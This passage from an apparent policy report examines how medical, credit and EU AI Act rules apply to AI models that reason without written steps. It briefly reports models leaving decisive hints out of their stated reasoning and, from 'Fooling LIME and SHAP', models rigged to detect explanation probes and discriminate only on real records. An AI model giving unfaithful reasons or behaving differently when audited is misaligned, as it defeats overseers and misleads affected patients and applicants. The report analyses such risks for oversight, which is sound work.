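Patients talk to UpDoc by voice or text. A language model handles the conversation, but a fixed algorithm sets the dose, as Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* explains. In *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed*, Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies apply for FDA clearance, finds the same division in the FDA's summary, which lists separate conversation and clinical services.

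A hospital could build the kidney-dose tool in the same way. A language model would find the patient's age, weight, sex and creatinine level in her notes, and an ordinary program would calculate 28.3. It would then matter much less whether the model reasoned in words. The model could still copy the wrong weight, so the screen would have to show the four inputs for the doctor to check.

### What 1,614 authorised devices prove

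The FDA's list of authorised AI devices had 1,614 entries after its update of 4 September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs (2026). Of the 1,451 devices authorised by the end of 2025, 1,104 (76 per cent) were in radiology. Software that analyses scans always fails the first condition for exemption, however well it explains its output. The FDA has nevertheless authorised many such products that use neural networks whose internal steps no radiologist can read, so opacity does not always prevent deployment in medicine.

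However, the list is weaker evidence than its length suggests. It doesn't record how opaque each device is, and the FDA finds entries by looking for AI-related terms in public summaries. FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* counted 1,247 devices on an earlier version and found that 96 per cent had come through 510(k) clearance. That route requires equivalence to an older product, which is a lower standard than a trial showing that patients do better.

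The devices also do a fairly narrow range of work. *How AI is used in FDA-authorized medical devices* (Singh, Bapna and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 1,016 authorisations and found that quantitative image analysis was still the most common use, though its share had recently declined. A July 2026 study, covered in AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*, found that many specialties that account for much of American medical care had few devices. An image-reading device typically answers one question about one kind of scan, so researchers can test it on thousands of scans whose correct answers they know.

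Very few of the AI-based devices on the FDA's list resemble a language model that gives medical advice. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026) reports that, as of September, no authorised device used generative AI or a large language model. UpDoc appears to be an exception, but its language model doesn't decide the dose.

### Advice on any question

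Testing can more fully replace visible steps when a tool accepts fewer different inputs. Suppose the kidney-dose tool accepts 60 ages, 100 weights, 50 creatinine levels and two sexes. A computer could compare the tool's answer with the formula's for all 600,000 combinations, so nobody would need to see the tool's steps.

If the doctor can instead type a question in her own words and paste in the patient's notes, no test can cover every input. According to MedTech Dive, a trade publication, generative AI is hard to regulate because it may accept open-ended inputs, perform several tasks and produce variable outputs. It can also invent convincing falsehoods, and the limits of its intended use are harder to establish.

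In August 2026, the FDA asked for ideas in a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which isn't guidance and changes no policy. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) summarizes it in detail. The FDA paper rates risk by how strongly the software directs or takes action and how much harm a wrong output could do. A cardiovascular risk score doesn't direct anyone to act. Advice on adjusting daily insulin is also only information, but it points to a particular action and a mistake could do serious harm, so its overall risk is high. Software for patients may also rank higher because patients can't check the output, which is close to the idea behind the fourth condition.

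The FDA suggests borrowing from the way medicine evaluates doctors to evaluate such devices. Doctors pass examinations, work under supervision and stay subject to review, without being tested on every case they might meet. Software evaluation would start with benchmarks of up to ten competencies, one of which includes adjusting doses for weight and kidney function. Others cover whether the device can detect when its answers are uncertain, whether it gives the same answer when a question is reworded, and how well it works for different groups of patients.

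Written steps could reveal the missing factor in a single case, while a benchmark could catch it only if it included patients whose dose depends on it. Suppose a benchmark has 500 kidney-dosing cases, half of them involving women, and the 0.85 factor changes the correct dose for 10 of these women. A model that always omits the factor gets 490 cases right, or 98 per cent. Separate scores by sex would show 100 per cent for men and 96 per cent for women, which might prompt someone to investigate.

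After benchmarking would come confirmation in more realistic settings. The paper describes five approaches, in increasing order of rigour:

1. running the device on past patients' data
2. shadow deployment, in which the device runs alongside real care but clinicians don't see its outputs
3. conversations with actors trained to play patients
4. clinicians' judgements of how it handled real cases
5. a prospective study, sometimes a randomised trial

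None of the ten competencies, as Innolitics lists them, measures whether a device's stated reasons match what produced its answer. A latent model could therefore compete on equal terms with one that writes its steps. The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. With a latent model, monitors could compare outputs with what happened to patients, but they would have less evidence for working out why the outputs had gone wrong.

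Makers and hospitals can't yet rely on any of this. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA left open which generative AI functions are devices at all, and that formal guidance could take months or years. (The EU has its own duties for medical AI, covered in the section on the AI Act.)

### Whether doctors use the reasons they get

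The fourth condition assumes that a professional who can see the basis for bad advice will reject it. Jabbour and colleagues tested a version of this assumption with 457 American hospital clinicians in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. They were right 73.0 per cent of the time without AI.

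They then saw predictions, some from a standard AI model and others from one with a deliberate bias, such as rating pneumonia as very likely in anyone aged 80 or over. Half the participants also saw heat maps marking the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the prediction. The researchers hoped the heat maps would expose a biased model. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points.

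| Predictions from | Without heat maps | With heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps recovered about two of the eleven points lost to the biased model, a difference that could be due to chance. This may be because a heat map shows which parts of an image influenced the model's output, but not what the model inferred from them.

Language models can give their reasons in words, but trials haven't shown that this solves the problem. In the GPT-4 experiment with radiologists described earlier, step-by-step reasoning raised overall accuracy but didn't help participants reject wrong advice. In 2025, Qazi and colleagues reported on 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a course in using AI and knew how to evaluate its output (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). One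 group could consult ChatGPT advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases, and the other saw advice without those errors. The first group averaged 73.3 per cent on diagnostic reasoning and the second 84.9 per cent, so the errors lowered scores even though the doctors could have ignored the advice.

Access to a language model can nevertheless improve care. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) studied 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi. A tool built on an OpenAI model checked clinicians' decisions in the background and alerted them to possible mistakes. Clinicians with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors than those without it. The study didn't separate the effect of the alerts from the effect of the reasons that came with them, so it provides little evidence about whether the clinicians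 needed to see any reasoning.

None of these experiments used an error like the missing 0.85, which a doctor can confirm by redoing a short calculation. To reject a diagnosis, a doctor has to weigh several signs against each other, and a fluent argument can make a wrong diagnosis seem reasonable. Written steps probably help most where each step has a definite right answer.

The experiments also didn't vary whether the reasons were faithful, though medical reasoning can be unfaithful, as Anthropic's quiz question about fish and Astra's results on patients' opinions showed. A doctor who reviews an unfaithful argument can still reject it if its medical claims are wrong. If the claims are plausible, she may have good reason to approve the recommendation but learn nothing about when the model will next make a mistake. For a hospital deciding whether to keep using the model, knowing when it will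 make mistakes matters more than knowing that one recommendation was sound.

### The argument over accuracy and reasons

The philosopher Alex London defends opaque systems in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). He points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and that researchers are still unsure why lithium stabilises mood. Doctors had good reason to use both because patients got better. Theories about how a treatment works have often turned out to be wrong, so a convincing explanation is poor protection against harm. On this view, a hospital should ask for proof that a system is accurate at the task it will perform, and would be wrong to choose a less accurate system because people can understand it.

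Doctors don't know how lithium works, but they regularly measure its level in a patient's blood because too much is toxic. This lets them catch trouble in the individual patient before serious harm occurs. A latent dosing model would need a comparable check, such as a later blood test for the drug. Aspirin also stays the same after its trials, whereas a supplier can update the language model inside a medical product. In its discussion paper, the FDA asks how device makers should detect such updates.

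Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) make a similar recommendation, based on a different argument, in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*. They argue that methods for explaining individual predictions are unreliable and give doctors false reassurance. If a heat map highlights part of a lung, a doctor may assume that the model detected the infection there, but it may have responded to something else in the same area. They would rather have developers test systems thoroughly than rely on such explanations. Jabbour's later results support their criticism of heat maps, but the criticism applies less well to written arithmetic that a model needs as working memory.

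*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a well-known case that shows why accuracy on past patients may not be enough. In an earlier project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, a readable model had learned that asthma lowered the risk. The pattern was real, but it arose because hospitals sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care. A system that used it to decide who could go home would have endangered asthmatic patients. The project's most accurate model was a neural network, and the researchers decided not to use it on patients because it might have learned the same pattern without anyone being able to see it.

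London's supporters can rightly reply that the network was never tested on the decision it would inform, but testing that is much more demanding. The first two of the FDA's five approaches would miss the error, because asthmatic patients in the old records had received intensive care, and those in a shadow deployment would still receive it. Clinicians judging individual cases might object to a low score for an asthmatic patient. If they didn't, the danger would appear only once the predictions began to change patients' care, whereas reading the model's rule exposed it before then.

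The philosophers Bjerring and Busch (2021) object in *Artificial Intelligence and Patient-Centered Decision-Making* that a doctor who follows a black box, even a highly accurate one, can't give her patient the information needed to share in the decision. The woman in the dosing example could agree to a reduced dose because her kidneys clear the drug slowly, but if her doctor can say only that the system recommends it, she has nothing to question or correct. Patients accept drugs whose mechanisms nobody can explain, so consent doesn't seem to require the model's full computation. It does require the facts that bear on the patient's choice, and a doctor who has only a recommendation may not know which facts those are.

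In *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) also object on practical grounds that a system benefits patients only through what doctors do with its output, so a slightly less accurate system that doctors understand could produce better care. The trials so far only partly support this. Showing doctors the system's reasons sometimes improved the combined performance of doctor and system, but it did little to help doctors reject bad advice.

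Liability gives doctors a more immediate reason to want to see the steps. A doctor who signs a prescription may have to defend it, and she is in a weak position if she couldn't have checked the advice behind it. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups are lobbying the FDA to hold developers responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices, arguing that developers are best placed to evaluate them. The exemption also ties responsibility to the ability to evaluate, since it spares the developer from device regulation only where the doctor can exercise her own judgement. If she can't see enough to do so, it is hard to justify leaving her with most of the blame.

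## Credit decisions: giving reasons for a refusal when the reasoning is hidden

An American lender that turns down a loan application must tell the applicant why, or that she can ask for the reasons. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a federal law against discrimination in lending, imposes this duty along with Regulation B, which implements the act. A lender has no way to get permission to refuse people without reasons comparable to the FDA clearance that a company can seek for medical software that can't show doctors the basis for its advice.

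A lender must give the specific, main reasons for refusing credit. Under the regulation's wording, as reproduced by the bank compliance forum BankersOnline, it is insufficient to state that the applicant "failed to achieve a qualifying score". *Comment for 1002.9*, the official interpretation from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is responsible for the regulation, adds that the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender must disclose a principal reason even if it would look odd to the applicant (the CFPB's example is the age of a car). But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the residence was too short.

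### Two withdrawn circulars

The CFPB applied these rules to complex algorithms in two circulars. One of them, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), concluded that a lender may not use an algorithm so complex that the lender can't give specific and accurate reasons, and that not understanding its own model is no defence. It also warned that post hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the decision, only approximate the model. A lender therefore has to be able to check the approximation, which may be impossible with less interpretable models.

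Under Circular 2023-03, which the CFPB (2024) later printed in the Federal Register, a lender may not tick the nearest reason on the regulation's sample forms if it doesn't describe the real one. For example, if a lender cut someone's credit limit because of what she had been buying, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague.

The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. Lenders must still give reasons for a refusal, because that duty comes from the act and the regulation. Neither these nor the official interpretation makes an exception for complex models. In *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025), the law firm Venable expects enforcement, supervision and private lawsuits to keep shaping what lenders have to do. But the explicit warning about post hoc explanations is gone, so a lender that relies on them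 now has a little more room to argue that a reasonable approximation is accurate enough.

### A refusal from a points-based score

Suppose a woman applies for a loan from a lender that scores applicants on five factors and approves anyone with at least 200 points. She gets 165 and is refused. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) describes two acceptable ways to choose which reasons to give her. The lender can compare her points for each factor with the average among applicants who just passed, or with the average among all applicants.

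| Factor | Her points | Average, just passed | Shortfall | Average, everyone | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of credit limits in use | 20 | 45 | 25 | 50 | 30 |
| Time at current address | 10 | 30 | 20 | 32 | 22 |
| Late payments | 45 | 60 | 15 | 70 | 25 |
| Debt payments relative to income | 50 | 45 | −5 | 50 | 0 |
| Length of credit history | 40 | 25 | −15 | 30 | −10 |
| Total | 165 | 205 | 40 | 232 | 67 |

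Both methods rank her use of credit first, but they differ on whether her address or her late payments come second. The CFPB accepts either method, and any other that produces substantially similar results. It sets no fixed number of reasons, though it considers more than four unlikely to help. So even a fully readable model doesn't determine which reasons are the "principal" ones. But anyone with the scorecard can redo the calculation, and the shortfalls add up exactly to the gap between her score and the average.

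### The same refusal from a latent model

Suppose the lender replaces the scorecard with a latent-reasoning model. The model reads her credit file and application, including her postcode, and outputs only "approve" or "refuse". It refuses her, and the lender has no points to compare.

The lender can still change one input at a time, as the maker of the dosing model could, here to a value typical of applicants who are just approved. Because a model that picks its output at random from its probabilities may answer differently each time, the lender runs it 200 times for each change. The effect of an input is then

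effect = refusal rate with her real data − refusal rate with that input changed

| Input changed | Refusals in 200 runs | Effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 180 | |
| Share of credit limits in use, 85% to 50% | 110 | 35 |
| Postcode | 130 | 25 |
| Time at current address, 8 months to 4 years | 150 | 15 |
| Late payments, two to one | 164 | 8 |
| Debt payments, 30% to 33% of income | 184 | −2 |
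| Length of credit history, 14 years to 7 | 190 | −5 |

If the lender did this with the scorecard, moving one factor at a time to the average among applicants who just passed, it would get the shortfalls in the first table. The method is therefore a natural extension of one the CFPB already accepts. It also showed that the postcode was the second most important input, which the lender needed to know. In the hint experiments, models often left the hint that had changed their answer out of their written reasoning. A lender that copied its reasons from a chain of thought could easily send an inaccurate notice that left out the postcode, so a lender whose model writes out its steps should run these tests too.

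### What the reruns miss

The table shows which inputs mattered but not how the model used them. Suppose another applicant once closed a credit card, and the model counts the card's old balance as current debt. The reruns would correctly show that card balances mattered, and the notice would give "share of credit limits in use" as a reason. If the model had written out its steps, a loan officer could see the closed card's balance in the sum. The applicant sees only the name of the factor. The lender needn't tell her the figure or say that it was too high, so she may never find out that the model miscalculated it.

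Changing one input at a time can also miss inputs that work together. Suppose a model usually refuses people who have either a recent move or a late payment. If an applicant has both, changing only one might leave her refusal rate at 90 per cent, so each input would appear to have no effect, even if changing both cut the rate to 20 per cent. A common remedy is the Shapley value, which averages an input's effect over every order in which the lender could make the changes. Here the first change has no effect and the second lowers the rate by 70 points, whichever input is changed first, so each input's average effect is 35 points. But the exact calculation requires testing every combination of changed and unchanged inputs. Five inputs have 32 combinations and 20 have 1,048,576, each of which might need 200 runs. In practice lenders have to estimate Shapley values from a sample of the combinations,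 which adds another approximation.

The act forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex and several other traits, and in many American cities a postcode is a fairly good predictor of race. The reruns show that the postcode affected the decision, but not whether the model used it as a proxy for race or for something like local unemployment. They may also understate its influence, because the model could still get the same information from the applicant's name and the shops on her bank statement after the postcode was changed.

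The same kind of test can reveal a lot when the input states a protected trait. Bowen, Price, Stein and Yang (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting*, gave language models loan applications based on real mortgage data and varied the applicant's race. Black applicants needed credit scores about 120 points higher than white applicants to be approved at the same rate. Instructing the models to use no bias removed most of the gap in approvals. Neither finding required access to the models' reasoning, but real applications rarely state the applicant's race.

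With 200 runs per row, chance gives the effects in the table margins of error of five to eight points. The lender therefore can't be confident that time at her address mattered more than late payments. Halving the margin would take four times as many runs, or 5,600 for one refused applicant. A lender with direct access to the model can often avoid this sampling error by reading the probability of "refuse" from the final step. It could also switch off the random choice so that the same application always got the same answer, but a slightly different wording of the application might still change that answer.

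If the random choice stays on, the model would approve this applicant in one run out of ten. Her refusal would then be partly due to chance, which no form lists as a reason.

A dishonest lender could also exploit the method. Altered applications sometimes look unnatural, for example when one lists four years at an address but the applicant's file shows she moved there last spring. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) built models that could detect the altered records used by two popular explanation methods, and that discriminated only on real records. The explanations then attributed the models' decisions to harmless factors. The researchers rigged these models deliberately, so the result doesn't show that ordinary lenders' models do the same. But a regulator who receives only the lender's table of effects has to trust how the lender produced it.

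### Reasons an applicant can use

As written, the official interpretation of Regulation B requires American lenders to disclose the factors behind a refusal, but not the reasoning that connected them to it. A lender doesn't have to explain why a short residence counted against an applicant, so it presumably doesn't have to reproduce a model's working either. The requirement is harder to apply to a general-purpose language model that hasn't been tested on lending data. Regulation B classes any system that isn't a statistically sound scoring system as "judgmental", and such a model might well fall into that class. The reasons must then relate to the factors "actually reviewed by the person making the decision", but there may be no such person. The sensible reading is that the model's inputs take the place of the facts a loan officer would have reviewed, but the interpretation doesn't settle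 this.

European courts have said more about what an explanation should contain. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people extra rights when a wholly automated decision affects them significantly, including a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued that it only calculated scores and that the banks made the decisions. In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice held (case C-634/21) that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. Otherwise applicants could ask only the bank for an explanation, even though only the agency knows how the score was calculated.

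In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, the court considered what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because she could not be expected to understand either. The court suggested that the company might satisfy the duty by telling her to what extent different data would have led to a different result. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which decides how much she may see.

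A lender with a latent model could produce that kind of comparison from its reruns, so the ruling is not the obstacle it might seem. "Actually applied" is harder to satisfy. The reruns reveal the effects of the model's procedure, and a court could reasonably ask whether a list of effects amounts to an account of principles. It could also ask how a regulator is to settle a dispute over a trade secret if the company doesn't know the secret either. (The EU's AI Act separately treats most credit scoring of individuals as high-risk.)

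An experiment by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British financial firms treat customers, found that more explanation is not always better for the applicant. In the FCA's *Credit where credit is due* (2025), participants tried to spot errors in credit decisions after receiving different kinds of explanation. Listing the data that the algorithm had used made it harder for people to notice wrong inputs but easier for them to challenge flawed logic, according to *FCA releases Research Note on the role of AI in credit decisions*, a summary by AFIA, an Australian finance industry body. Such a list could therefore hinder an applicant whose file contains another person's debt but help one who was refused because of her postcode. No single notice seems likely to be best for both, and a full record of the model's steps might be worse than a short list for the applicant with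 the error in their file.

### What bank supervisors ask of a model

Bank supervisors worry instead that a bad model will lose the bank money. From 2011 their main American guidance was SR 11-7, issued by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The agencies asked banks to validate a model by checking that its design was sound, monitoring it in use and comparing its predictions with what happened.

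On 17 April 2026 the agencies replaced it with SR 26-2 (Federal Reserve, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, 2026). The new guidance keeps the three parts of validation but makes more allowance for models that nobody can read. Where examining a model's theoretical construction is impractical, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* allows a bank to use "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models". A bank could benchmark a credit model by running it beside the old scorecard and investigating the applications on which the two give different results.

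Comparing predictions with outcomes is difficult in lending because a bank sees outcomes only for the loans it approves. If it refuses 300 of 1,000 applicants, it never learns whether those 300 would have repaid. A model that wrongly refuses good customers can therefore have an excellent record on the loans it approves. The asthma patients in the pneumonia study raised a similar problem, because the hospital's own decisions had shaped the data. A bank can find wrongful refusals by reading the model's steps, without lending to anyone it rejected. It can also approve a small random sample of rejected applicants and see whether they repay, which costs money but works on any model.

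However, SR 26-2 doesn't cover the models this discussion is mostly about, because a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". A latent model such as a looped network might count as an ordinary, non-generative model if it outputs only a probability of default. One with much the same internal computation that also writes a letter to the applicant would fall outside the guidance. The guidance is also weaker than its predecessor's reputation. The agencies expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, whereas the 2011 text set no size threshold, as Management Solutions, a consultancy, notes. And the agencies won't criticise a bank merely for not following it.

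An opinion article in American Banker argues that the footnote gives banks no relief, because other rules on what they do with a model's output haven't changed. That is right about refusal notices, which Regulation B requires regardless of the model a lender uses. The argument is weaker for validation, because the agencies say only that a bank's existing risk practices should guide its controls for excluded tools, which leaves each bank to decide how well it needs to understand them. In OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies promised a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative AI, "in the near future".

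British supervisors have kept generative AI within their general approach. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks' soundness, relies on SS1/23, a 2023 statement of principles for managing models, including independent validation. In October 2025 the PRA met 21 firms to discuss how the principles apply to AI, according to the Bank of England's *The PRA holds model risk management roundtable on artificial intelligence* (2025). The PRA raised explainability and the sorting of models into tiers by risk, among other topics, according to a later letter reproduced by RegAlert. Most firms at a separate set of meetings saw no need yet for detailed rules on AI, though firms have an interest in saying so. The Bank of England (2026) reports that they liked the present framework because it left them enough room to innovate.

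The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published in October, gives examples of good and poor practice drawn from its supervision and from firms that test AI with its help. *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published on 24 November, sets out the FCA's expectations for firms, technology providers and social media platforms that offer AI agents in finance. Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, reports that the FCA is mainly concerned about agents that go beyond giving information to move money, invest or arrange borrowing. Firms have to work out which of these activities need authorisation.

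When an AI agent arranges a customer's borrowing, the agent's reasons can be missing as well as the lender's. If the agent approaches only three of ten lenders, the other seven never refuse her, so none of them owes her a notice. The agent may have skipped them for a good reason or a bad one, and its choice could harm her as much as a refusal.

### What lenders use language models for

Most lending decisions described as AI still come from statistical models that estimate the probability of default from a table of facts. Language models entered finance mainly through other work. By 2025, JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, had given about 200,000 employees an assistant for tasks such as drafting and summarising. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) describes AI as rapidly becoming a central component of the financial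 system, but it is referring to AI in general, including its use in fraud detection, customer service and trading.

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey it ran with the FCA, gives a rough baseline. Three-quarters of firms were using AI. Foundation models, which include large language models, accounted for 17 per cent of uses, and only 2 per cent of uses involved fully autonomous decisions. Nearly half the firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, largely because they had bought it from someone else. These figures predate the current generation of agents, and Albu reports that by November 2026 the FCA saw firms moving from experimenting with agents to deploying them.

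A latent language model that refuses loans by itself is therefore still largely hypothetical. More likely, a language model reads payslips and bank statements, a scorecard makes the decision, and perhaps another language model drafts the letter. The drafting model could still introduce an error by rewording "time at current address" as something that sounds more natural but is no longer the real reason.

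### Rudin's case for readable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin would have lenders avoid the problem by using interpretable models instead of black boxes. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argues that a post hoc explanation can't be completely faithful, because if it matched the model in every case, it would be the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that is right for 90 per cent of applicants gives the other 10 per cent false reasons. She proposes that nobody should use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs as well.

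Rudin thinks the supposed tradeoff between readability and accuracy is mostly a myth for tables of meaningful facts, such as a credit file, so this rule would usually sacrifice little accuracy. Her best-known example comes from criminal justice, where a model that fits in a few lines and uses age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary scoring system used by American courts. In a 2018 credit competition, the scoring company FICO invited researchers to build a black box from data on home-equity loans and then explain it. Rudin's team entered a readable model instead, and she and Joanna Radin later reported that it was about as accurate as the black boxes.

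Blattner, Nelson and Spiess share some of Rudin's distrust of post hoc explanations but reject her remedy. In *Unpacking the Black Box* (2021), a theoretical paper with an application to consumer lending, they find that restricting lenders to models simple enough to be fully transparent is inefficient if the best model is complex and the lender's aims aren't too far from the regulator's. They would let lenders use complex models and have regulators audit them for a specific harm, such as racial disparities. They also criticise general-purpose explanations because these describe a model's average behaviour and can miss the part a regulator cares about.

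Another reply is that people may overlook a readable model's mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021), participants estimated apartment prices with help from a model. Those who could see a simple model's workings were better at predicting its output but worse at noticing when it had made a large mistake, apparently because they had too much to look at. This weakens the claim that a readable model is enough to protect people. The finding matters less for refusal notices, because a scorecard's reasons are exact whether or not the loan officer is paying attention.

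For an ordinary loan, Rudin's argument seems stronger. The data come in a table, the applicant is owed accurate reasons, and a lender would need to show a substantial gain in accuracy to justify the reruns and their margins of error. Her case is weaker where the useful information is in prose, such as a small firm's business plan, because a scorecard can't take prose as input. A lender could have a language model rate the plan from 1 to 10 and add the rating to the scorecard as one more factor. The arithmetic would be readable, but if the rating caused the refusal, the notice would have to give "quality of business plan" as the reason. An owner who asked what was wrong with the plan would again be questioning a model that hadn't written down its steps.

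## The EU AI Act: what high-risk rules ask of a system that shows no steps

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates AI systems mainly by what people use them for. A latent model that scores loan applicants therefore falls under the same rules as one that writes out its reasoning. Among the systems it permits, the Act sets the strictest rules for those it classes as "high-risk". In July 2026 an amending law, the digital omnibus, postponed most of these rules, and as of December 2026 the postponed rules do not yet apply.

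### Two ways to become high-risk

A system is high-risk if its intended use is listed in Annex III of the Act, which, according to National Law Review, includes credit assessment, employment and law enforcement. The credit category concerns individuals, so a model that rates a company's business plan would normally fall outside it. A maker can also exempt a listed system from high-risk status by documenting that it poses no significant risk, unless the system profiles people.

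Second, an AI system is high-risk under product law if it is, or is a safety component of, a product that is listed in Annex I and needs an outside body's approval. Medical devices are on that list, and EU law generally requires this approval for software that informs treatment decisions. The kidney-dose tool would therefore be high-risk even if it showed the doctor every step, whereas in the United States showing the steps could exempt it from device regulation.

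Most duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system. Deployers, such as hospitals or banks that use the system, also have some duties.

### Article 12: logs

According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must allow the "automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout its lifetime. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* explains that the logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system after its sale.

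A latent system can log its inputs, outputs, version and number of loops. If the dosing model omitted the factor for women, a hospital could search these logs for the patients affected and recalculate their doses. An investigator couldn't learn from the logs why the model made the mistake, even if they included its hidden states. But a recommendation can count as an "event", and these purposes don't require each step of the computation to count as one.

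*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that ordinary logs of inputs, outputs, versions and errors don't satisfy Article 12 when people and AI work together on high-risk tasks, because many serious failures come from confusion over who was responsible or from oversight that nobody exercised. A hospital could meet much of this objection by recording whether the doctor opened a recommendation, changed it or asked a colleague, and it could do this equally well with a latent model.

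### Article 13: information for the hospital or bank

The European Commission's *Article 13* requires the operation of a high-risk system to be "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must supply instructions that state the system's tested accuracy and the circumstances that could reduce it. When appropriate, the instructions must also state how the system performs for particular groups of people.

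A latent system's maker can supply all of this. Separate accuracy figures for men and women might show that the dosing model does worse for women, as in the benchmark example earlier. The maker could also include attributions, such as a table showing how changing each input changes the output. But the doctor couldn't tell from either one whether today's recommendation is wrong.

The article requires the instructions to describe the system's ability to provide information "relevant to explain its output", but only "where applicable". This qualification implies that some high-risk systems will have no such ability, which is hard to reconcile with a general duty to show reasoning.

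### Article 14: human oversight

People must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* lists what the people assigned to this must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and detect anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- "correctly interpret" the output
- disregard or override it
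- stop the system safely

A doctor using a dosing tool that uses latent reasoning would have no written steps to check. The tool's maker could still easily let her override it, and could also train her on its known weaknesses, show her the inputs and send doubtful cases to a pharmacist. Without written steps, a stop button is also of limited use. An AI agent's written plan for a long task may give a supervisor reason to stop it before it does anything harmful, but with a latent agent, the supervisor may have to wait for a suspicious action.

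*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) treats understanding a system's limits and interpreting its outputs correctly as key requirements of the article. A regulator could test both by planting 20 wrong doses among 200 recommendations and counting how many of the wrong doses doctors override. The experiment with radiologists suggested that written steps might not guarantee a good result. A latent tool with an automatic check against the formula might do better, but only for advice that a formula can check.

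### Article 86: an explanation for the person affected

Article 86 lets a person ask a deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision that affects her and of "the main elements of the decision taken" (European Commission, *Article 86*). This right applies if the deployer based the decision on the output of an Annex III system, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and she considers it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

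The woman who was refused a loan could use this right, but the patient whose dose came from a medical device could not, unless the device's use also appeared in Annex III. The lender could tell the woman that a model had recommended refusal, that a loan officer had followed the recommendation, and that her credit use and postcode had mattered most. It could identify those two factors from the reruns described in the previous section. It couldn't explain how the model had got from her postcode to a refusal, but the article requires an explanation of the main elements of the decision and doesn't mention the model's computation.

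Commentators disagree about how much the Article 86 right adds. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. The GDPR, as the EU court has interpreted it, already covers many automated credit decisions. An opinion article published by AlgoSoc argues that Article 86 may therefore have limited practical effect. The right seems most useful where a person makes the final decision and doesn't rely on the model heavily enough for the GDPR right to apply.

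The European consumer organisation BEUC wants more from it, and in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) demands explanations that let people challenge decisions effectively. A list of factors might fail that standard, because a true reason can hide an error, as with the closed credit card in the previous section.

Lenders must also assess a credit system's effect on fundamental rights before using it, according to the commentary *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*. For a latent model, they would have to base this assessment on tests of its outputs.

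### Whether readable steps are required

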